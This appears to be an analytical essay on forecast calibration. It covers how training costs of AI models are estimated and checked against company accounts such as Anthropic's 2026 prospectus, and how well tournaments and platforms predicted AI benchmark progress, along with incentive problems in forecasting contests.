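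The government's written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, mainly regulates how analysts express their judgements. Since 2015 it has assigned probability ranges to set phrases. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and they may not state both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

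There seems to be no public evidence that the directive made analysts more accurate, and finding out would require scoring their judgements. The fixed phrases are better than leaving each reader to guess what "likely" means, but they discard information. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of the range, may be as much as 12.5 percentage points away from what the analyst believes. At worst, that worsens the score by 0.03 on the tournament's Brier scale, about as much as an hour of training improved it.

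### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Even a long record of scored forecasts can mislead if the scores measure only calibration. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A simplified version of their strategy uses the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of the rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. If it rains on six of ten days given a 40% chance, the tally for 40% is plus two.

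Each morning, the forecaster looks for a forecast whose tally is zero and repeats it. If there isn't one, the tally for 0% must be positive and the tally for 100% negative, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. There must then be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more often than the lower one predicted and less often than the higher one predicted. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller imbalance.

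Suppose the imbalances are equal, so the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the tally for 50% improves by 0.5 or the tally for 40% worsens by 0.6. If it stays dry, either the tally for 40% improves by 0.4 or the tally for 50% worsens by 0.5. In both cases the tallies worsen by 0.05 on average. This comes from the gap between the two forecasts, so it shrinks if the forecaster uses a finer scale. Over thousands of days the tallies stay small compared with the number of forecasts, so the record looks calibrated. The coin is essential because an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecast in advance could make it rain after every low forecast and keep it dry after every high one.

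Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that uses only a forecaster's predictions and the outcomes, provided someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. His argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who chose second, knowing the probabilities nature had set, could pass by reporting them. In games of this kind, a player who may randomize does as well choosing first, so some randomized strategy passes just as reliably without that knowledge.

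This trick is much less useful when forecasters are compared on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into the variability of the events, calibration, and resolution, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Variability is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so the scores of well-calibrated forecasters differ only because of resolution. The trick produces calibration but almost no resolution, so the strategist scores worse than an informed rival, as did the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning.

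*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on a level playing field for this kind of comparison. But a forecaster can rank first without knowing much if the others do worse. A strategist can also copy a well-informed rival if the organizers publish forecasts while a question is still open.

### Many questions, quick answers and no stake

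The accountability experiment used 135 questions. With only ten, the gap between the outcome and process groups would have been about the size of its standard error, and so indistinguishable from chance, even though each group's forecast averaged the views of hundreds of people. A single forecaster's record is noisier because it lacks that averaging.

The questions also resolved quickly enough for people to learn from them. Chang and colleagues think their results apply best to forecasts one or two years ahead, but leave open whether they would hold when people get less feedback. Someone forecasting ten years ahead might wait that long for a first score.

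The volunteers also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, because they were forecasting other people's elections and wars and were paid the same whatever they said. A leader board may be enough to make such people careful, but it is a small reward compared with the toll-road contract that AECOM's client was bidding for. Even without a financial stake, accountability can fail when a subject is too random or too political. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgements on such subjects, and sometimes made them worse.

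## Estimates of AI training costs and the company accounts that test them

Volunteers in the intelligence tournaments learned the answers to most questions within months, but people who estimate the cost of training an AI model may never learn the true figure, because developers seldom publish it. Outsiders estimate it from what they can learn about the developer's chips and how long they ran. For years they had almost nothing to check these estimates against, but around the start of 2026 AI developers began publishing their accounts to sell shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in October.

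### Pricing a run from its chips

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed method for estimating training costs and applies it to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most computationally intensive at its release. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. If a developer hasn't published these, the researchers divide the total computation by the speed at which the chips probably ran.

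The researchers then estimate the hardware's value. Nvidia's A100 chip sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that cost by 1.66, and including the network that joins the servers multiplies it by a further 1.23, so each working chip costs about $31,000. Newer chips offer more computation per dollar, so the researchers assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year. If training starts a year after the purchase, each chip is worth about $22,000.

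The researchers charge the run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, which accountants call an amortized cost:

hardware cost = starting value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the initial yearly rate of loss, but the loss over a full year is 28% because the rate applies to a value that keeps falling. In this example, an hour on one chip costs 82 cents, and a run of a million chip-hours costs $820,000. The researchers add the cost of electricity, which they calculate from the chips' power draw, the overhead for cooling and the industrial price of power. Electricity averages 9% of the combined cost.

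A quicker method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider, and gives figures about twice as high on average. The researchers think this method overstates what large developers pay, since most own their chips or negotiate private deals.

Both methods cover only the cost of the final training run. For four models, the researchers also estimated the development cost. They multiplied the final run's computation by 2.2 to allow for experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. They estimated staff costs from the lists of contributors. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had 284 contributors. The researchers assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model and cost $330,000 for a full year. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the four models' development costs.

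### Four prices for GPT-4

The same model can have very different prices depending on what the estimate covers.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices, if the average ratio of two applies | about $80 million |
| Lost hardware value over the whole development | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

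The $800 million figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether it can afford to compete with OpenAI, because the company must have the money before training starts. To compare GPT-4's cost with the revenue it earned, one of the smaller figures is more appropriate, since OpenAI could reuse the chips after training.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in their figures by giving each input a range and running the same kind of simulation as NASA's project teams. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range for the amortized cost was 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4's final run is $12 million to $160 million. The main unknowns were the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The purchase price of the hardware depends on fewer unknowns, and its range was 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4. The two ranges don't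 overlap, so for GPT-4 the choice of definition of cost matters more than the uncertainty about the inputs.

The researchers found only two models with public records good enough to check the amortized method. One was BLOOM, which an international group trained with a grant of about €3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a cost of about $1.2 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.8 million. The other was Meta's OPT-175B. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million.

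Both recorded costs were higher than the estimates, by factors of 1.5 and 2.8, but fell inside the 90% ranges. Two such results are very little evidence of calibration, because ranges that contained the true cost only 70% of the time would still contain both costs about half the time. The recorded costs may reflect rental prices rather than lost hardware value, which would explain why the amortized estimates were lower.

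### A billion dollars by 2027

The amortized cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to January 2027 is about 3.8 years, so the trend gives

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion.

Cottier and colleagues concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Their 90% range for cost growth was a factor of 2.0 to 2.9 a year, which gives a cost of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

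That range is too narrow for a forecast of one run's cost because it treats GPT-4's $40 million cost as known. If the error in that cost is independent of the error in the growth rate, combining them widens the range to roughly $0.3 billion to $5 billion. The growth range also describes the average trend, and the costs of individual models vary widely around it. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year and the forecast to $2.6 billion. The researchers had to estimate what TPUs cost because Google doesn't sell them.

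Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to climb much faster than the trend from GPT-4, which gives about $190 million for the end of 2024 and $600 million for April 2026. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within two years.

Epoch's later work gives the trend some support. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The trend for early 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, is about $220 million amortized, or perhaps $440 million at cloud prices. The trend was about right if GPT-4.5 took most of the $500 million, but too high if OpenAI spread the money more evenly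 across its models. Epoch produced both estimates, so the comparison isn't independent.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at under $6 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. There is no obvious reason to doubt the arithmetic, but the figure covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek stated, leaves out earlier research and experiments.

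DeepSeek's figure for V3 covers only the final training run, so it should be compared with what OpenAI spent on final runs. In 2024 that was about $500 million, roughly 90 times as much, and it covered several models. The gap that remains after allowing for this may reflect smaller models and cheaper methods. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development that year was around $5 billion, almost 900 times DeepSeek's figure, so using that total makes the gap look ten times as large.

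Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was typical in spending so little on final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the computation each released model required:

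cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × hourly rent

The speed that chips achieve in training and the rent paid for them are hard to observe from outside the company. For the main stage of training, Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieved 15% to 35% of their top speed and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour each. A run of 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) then costs $1.2 million at the highest speed and lowest rent, and $5.6 million at the lowest speed and highest rent.

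Final runs took an estimated 9.6% of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that run lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but the calculation still includes the experiments used to develop the model.

These shares also cast doubt on the multiplier of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4's development. Research computing cost about ten times as much as final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and more than four times at MiniMax. All three ratios are above the top of the earlier 90% range. The comparison isn't exact, because Cottier and colleagues were estimating the computation that went into one model, while the company totals include basic research and unreleased models. Experiments also leave chips idle more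 often than final runs do, which raises costs without adding computation.

Even so, the choice of multiplier makes a large difference. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.2 gives about $90 million, and by ten gives $400 million. The higher figure is closer to what a company must spend to be able to produce such a model, while the lower one is closer to what it would save by cancelling that model and continuing its other research.

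### What Anthropic disclosed

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a draft of the prospectus, gives $7.33 billion for all of 2025, about three times the 2024 figure.

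Before the prospectus, outsiders relied on leaks. Epoch AI had used figures from the news site The Information, which in late 2025 put Anthropic's spending for that year at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) cited reports that Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's roughly $16 billion. It also cited a report that Anthropic's quarterly spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that actual second-quarter spending was $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first.

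| Quantity | Earlier figure | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing in 2025, leaked projection | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Computing in 2025, from OpenAI's bill | about $6.5 billion | $7.33 billion | 11% too low |
| Computing, first quarter of 2026 | about $3 billion | $3.35 billion | 10% too low |
| Computing, second quarter of 2026 | about $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 7% too high |
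| All expenses in 2025, leaked projection | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The computing figures were far more accurate than can be expected of an estimate for a single training run. But most of them came from inside the companies, so they show that the leaks were accurate, not that outsiders can work out a company's spending from its chips. Small errors in the totals also produced a larger error in the growth rate. The reports implied that quarterly spending would double, but it rose by about two thirds.

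Anthropic called the leaked projection for 2025 optimistic. It projected revenue of $4.5 billion, close to the actual figure of nearly $4.6 billion, and most of the error was in costs. Part of the gap in total expenses may come from a difference in definitions, because the projection used a measure of profit that excludes costs such as depreciation.

Like DeepSeek's figure, a leaked figure can be accurate but misleading. According to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, the writer Ed Zitron reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. The disclosed totals are consistent with that figure, but it understated Anthropic's total cloud spending because it excluded spending on Google, its other main supplier at the time.

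OpenAI has not published a prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 reached the press and showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That roughly matches the $16 billion already reported for cloud computing, but the check is loose because OpenAI also rents from other companies and may pay Microsoft for things other than computing.

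All the earlier figures in the table are single numbers, so readers can measure their errors but not their calibration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* instead gives a median and a 90% range for each quantity in its estimates of how much computing power the main developers use. Once enough companies have published accounts, anyone could check calibration by counting how often such ranges contained the disclosed figure.

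Epoch AI has since extended the series beyond the prospectus. Its *The finances of AI* summarizes an analysis of 18 November 2026, which found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Both rates are well above the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found for single training runs, but the totals include the cost of serving customers, which can grow rapidly even if training costs don't.

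### What one run cost

Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives no cost for any single training run. The company describes its computing as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It names the kinds of chips it uses but doesn't say how many of each.

Anthropic reports the cost of serving paying customers, which was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. Any single final training run in that half-year must have cost less than these three combined, which is only a loose upper limit.

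The shares that Denain and Wu found at other companies allow a tighter estimate. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic spent about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on all its final runs in that half-year. Cottier and colleagues' trend gives about $600 million amortized for the most expensive run of spring 2026, or perhaps $1.2 billion at cloud prices. Anthropic mostly rents its chips, so the cloud price is the better comparison. The accounts therefore fit the trend only if the share spent on final runs was near the top of the range and one run took nearly all of that money.

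The forecast for January 2027 has the same ambiguity. A run that costs $1.1 billion by the amortized method might cost more than $2 billion in the accounts of a company that rents its chips, where it would be an unlabelled part of a much larger bill. A billion-dollar run by early 2027 looks plausible on these numbers, but outsiders could not confirm it from the prospectus.

The accounts are more informative about Amodei's forecasts because his figures were so large. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on computing in 2024, so a run costing close to $1 billion would have taken some 40% of that. OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about half a billion dollars in total. Anthropic spent about $10.7 billion on all its computing from January 2025 to March 2026, so it can't have carried out the forecast $10 billion run by April 2026 while also serving customers and developing several models.

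Amodei was talking about the industry, and these accounts don't rule out a larger run at Google or Meta. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, and by that measure his figures were probably several times too high for 2024 and further off for 2026. He may instead have meant the price of the hardware, which would make his dates much more reasonable, since GPT-4's hardware had already cost about $800 million. Anthropic was raising money, and high cost forecasts can help a company do that, but the size of the error doesn't show whether he believed his figures.

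### Forecasts backed by contracts

Anthropic also makes a forecast when it orders computing power, because it has to order a year or more before it knows how many customers it will have. It loses money if the forecast is wrong. In February 2026, Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing starting at the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*. Growth arriving one year late would be enough to cause this.

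Ordering too little compute loses a company sales, but ordering too much is more likely to destroy it, so the best order is smaller than the company's median forecast of what it will need. An outsider who treats the size of Anthropic's orders as its central forecast will therefore underestimate the demand the company expects.

The accounts fit with Anthropic having ordered computing power cautiously. The company says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, and its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But a company that ordered enough to meet its median forecast would see the same results if demand then turned out higher than expected.

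Published totals for the orders differ because they cover different contracts at different dates. Tom's Hardware added up about $800 billion of deals in the prospectus, Reuters gave $518 billion from the earlier draft, and UA.News, relaying Fortune, gave between $542 billion and $567 billion. Some of the contracts are also easy to leave. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice. A company that can cancel a contract has risked much less on its forecast than the contract's full value suggests.

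### Whether past runs can serve as a reference class

British transport planners can calculate uplifts for cost overruns because records give the budgeted and actual cost of each past railway. Neither figure is available for the 41 models that Cottier and colleagues studied. Their costs are estimates, all made by the same method, so a mistaken assumption would shift many of them in the same direction. Without budgets from before the training runs, nobody can say whether developers tend to overrun, or by how much.

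The estimates provide a growth trend and a rough idea of how far single models depart from it. A sceptical reader can see from them that Amodei's figure for 2024 was about five times the trend, but couldn't use them to set a budget with an 85% chance of being sufficient.

Changes in the chip market also make the cost of old training runs a poor guide to the cost of new ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in July 2026, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, that spot rents for computing had risen by more than 40% since February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, roughly twice the spot rate. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* also describes Anthropic as paying higher prices for scarce capacity.

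Rising rents are a particular problem for the amortized method, which prices a run by the value the chips lose. Chips that rent for more each month may be losing hardly any value. The formula would then give a hardware cost close to zero, even though renting the same chips had never been so expensive. Cottier and colleagues tested other rates of depreciation and found that their results changed little, but they didn't test a market in which old chips hold their value. In such a market, the rental price is the better measure because it is the income the owner gives up by using the chips for training.

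The ratio of development cost to final run cost might have been more stable than either cost alone, as cost overruns are for railways. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a higher share on final runs, since these companies can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fitted that pattern and Z.ai didn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

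Developers are in a better position because they know both what they planned to spend on each run and what they spent, but even they have few large runs to compare. Oxford Global Projects considered fewer than 20 projects too few for a reference class. A developer that finished four large runs a year would need five years to reach 20, and if costs kept growing at 2.4 times a year, its newest runs would by then cost about 80 times as much as its first.

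## Scored forecasts of AI benchmarks and compute

Outsiders can check a forecast of how Anthropic's models will score on a public benchmark, but not a forecast of what the company paid for one training run. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Forecasting platforms have scored thousands of forecasts about AI since 2020, some for prize money, and this record can now be checked for calibration.

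### A paid contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. His group had built one of them, MATH, from mathematics competition problems. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether systems could recognize actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could recognize objects in images altered to fool them.

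*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that each question had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payments for the later dates. Forecasters from Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule, gave full probability distributions.

For June 2022, the forecasters' central forecast on MATH was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer, somewhat too low for videos and somewhat too high for altered images. For 2025 they had forecast just over 50% on MATH, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. Models reached that score about three years early.

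Hypermind's software contributed to the errors because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without this limit. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

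The MATH error also depended on a single day, because the paper that raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% appeared the day the question closed. If it had appeared a day later, a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A forecaster who expected a jump at some unknown date should have put most of the probability near the existing score and some much higher. Lifland said he would probably have given high scores more weight if the software had let him combine several distributions.

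A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release, which is another use of the outside view. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example chosen after the event is weak evidence, but forecasters could have used a full list of benchmarks as a reference class.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Their MATH range was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far above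 their range.

Three of Hypermind's four forecasts for MATH and MMLU over two years were much too low. A calibrated forecaster giving four 90% intervals with independent errors would miss at least three about one time in 270. These errors weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised both scores, but the record is still poor for people with money at stake.

Steinhardt nevertheless became more hopeful about incentives. In 2022, conversations with AI researchers had led him to think they would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later, researchers who had made formal forecasts in another tournament looked better than both its superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters. He attributed part of the difference to effort, since the researchers were now giving numbers for a small reward, and part to selection, since researchers who volunteer forecasts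 may be the ones who are good at forecasting. He had no comparison group of researchers who made formal forecasts without a reward, so the tournament can't separate the two effects.

Rewards for accuracy also tempt people to use confidential information. One contestant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another reader replied that he would rather have the more accurate forecast. The contestant answered that people who learn such results in confidence have a duty not to trade on them. If they respect that duty, the people who know most about a developer's next model won't contribute to public forecasts of it.

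### Experts and superforecasters

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 specialists and superforecasters. They forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI outcomes.

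| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These figures make the forecasts look worse than they were. Participants in the tournament typically gave percentiles for numerical questions, so the figures for the three benchmarks are probably the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on such questions. The MATH result, at 21.4%, would then be inside the middle 80% of the experts' distribution, as would the other two benchmark results. Only the olympiad medal was outside that range for the experts, compared with three of the four outcomes for the superforecasters.

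Part of the experts' advantage came from following the news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their forecast for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, barely above the score a paper had just reported. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the paper or had run out of time to account for it. They later raised their forecasts.

The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the climate experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Expecting rapid progress improves forecasts about AI but worsens those about hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

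The typical member of each group failed to beat simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The researchers also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, then, a good score on benchmarks gives little reason to trust one participant's view of the distant future over another's.

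### What the largest run would cost

Tournament participants also forecast how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. About a third of these experts specialized in neither AI nor existential risk.

Both medians were probably far too low, though this judgment relies on estimated costs rather than company accounts. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final training run cost more than the superforecasters' median. Their cost trend reaches about $190 million at the end of 2024, more than five times the superforecasters' median and about three times the experts'.

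The teams gave written reasons for their low forecasts. Some noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. One team calculated that an earlier trend implied a cost of between $200 million and $1.5 billion for the largest experiment of 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of training text. The teams had good reasons to distrust the earlier trend, but many forecast almost no growth instead.

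The superforecasters' answers imply that spending on the largest experiment will grow by 6% to 11% a year from 2024 to 2050. Epoch AI's 2023 model used a range of 34% to 91%. Hadshar put the tournament's figures into that model, which estimates when AI will transform the economy. The superforecasters' figures moved its median date from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052, mainly because of the slower growth in spending.

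### Newer forecasts

Some more recent forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also close for two benchmarks of programming and AI research. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer hacking.

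The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. For 2026, the panel's median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but models have reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

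The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes another round, in which the panel forecast time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organization METR estimates it by giving models tasks of many lengths. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. For the median forecast to be right, the horizon could grow by only 10% in the rest of the year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024.

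*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) likewise reports that its writer's mid-January forecast of the end-of-year 50% horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### Metaculus's record

Metaculus has the longest list of settled questions about AI. Its staff analysed forecasts by more than 2,000 people on 64 yes-or-no questions, using a Brier score on which lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus community's median forecast scored 0.207. A combined forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

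The staff were answering a critic who had called the community's performance "near chance". They calculated that even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, the community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many questions could easily have gone either way. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, though 64 questions are too few to rule out moderate errors.

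But 0.25 is an easy score to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", answering 30% to all of them would have scored 0.21, as with the daily rain forecasts. We can't judge the community's skill without knowing how far the share of questions that resolved "yes" was from half.

Metaculus staff scored forecasts on 88 numerical questions by, in effect, averaging the Brier score over every possible question of the form "will the figure be below x?" The community median scored 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. A weighted version of the community forecast did slightly worse than the median, at 0.103. According to the staff, the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes increased the penalty. The questions also covered funding, export bans and company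 strategy, so a good average score is weak evidence that the community can predict the next sudden jump on a benchmark.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) also offered prizes, with a pool of $50,000 for 90 questions, or about $560 per question. Forecasters shared that money, and a serious forecast of one benchmark can easily take more than $560 worth of an expert's time.

### When only the winner is paid

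A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best expected score, but in most contests they want to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. This raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples her estimated chance of winning.

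Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a data-science website, to forecast American college basketball games. He told Kaggle's staff that he had modelled both who would win each game and what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the strictly best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, and a score of 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome,

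chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) ÷ n.

These chances always add up to one. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she is most likely to win the prize if she reports honestly. In the example, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

The lottery barely favours the better forecaster. For contests with many questions, the researchers propose holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but that number may have to be very large. If two people's scores differed by as much as those of Metaculus's two methods on yes-or-no questions (0.207 and 0.182), the better one would need more than 4,000 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize.

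This version also keeps forecasters honest only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change their beliefs about the others. Benchmark questions don't meet that condition, because a single new model can raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can have reason to misreport even over many questions, where many people assume contestants will be honest. Suppose one contestant can predict each of 12 independent events with 90% certainty, while her rivals know nothing and answer 50%. If she reports 90% each time, she wins when at least 9 events turn out as she expects. If she reports 70%, she needs only 8. Her chance of losing falls from 2.6% to 0.4%, though her expected score gets worse.

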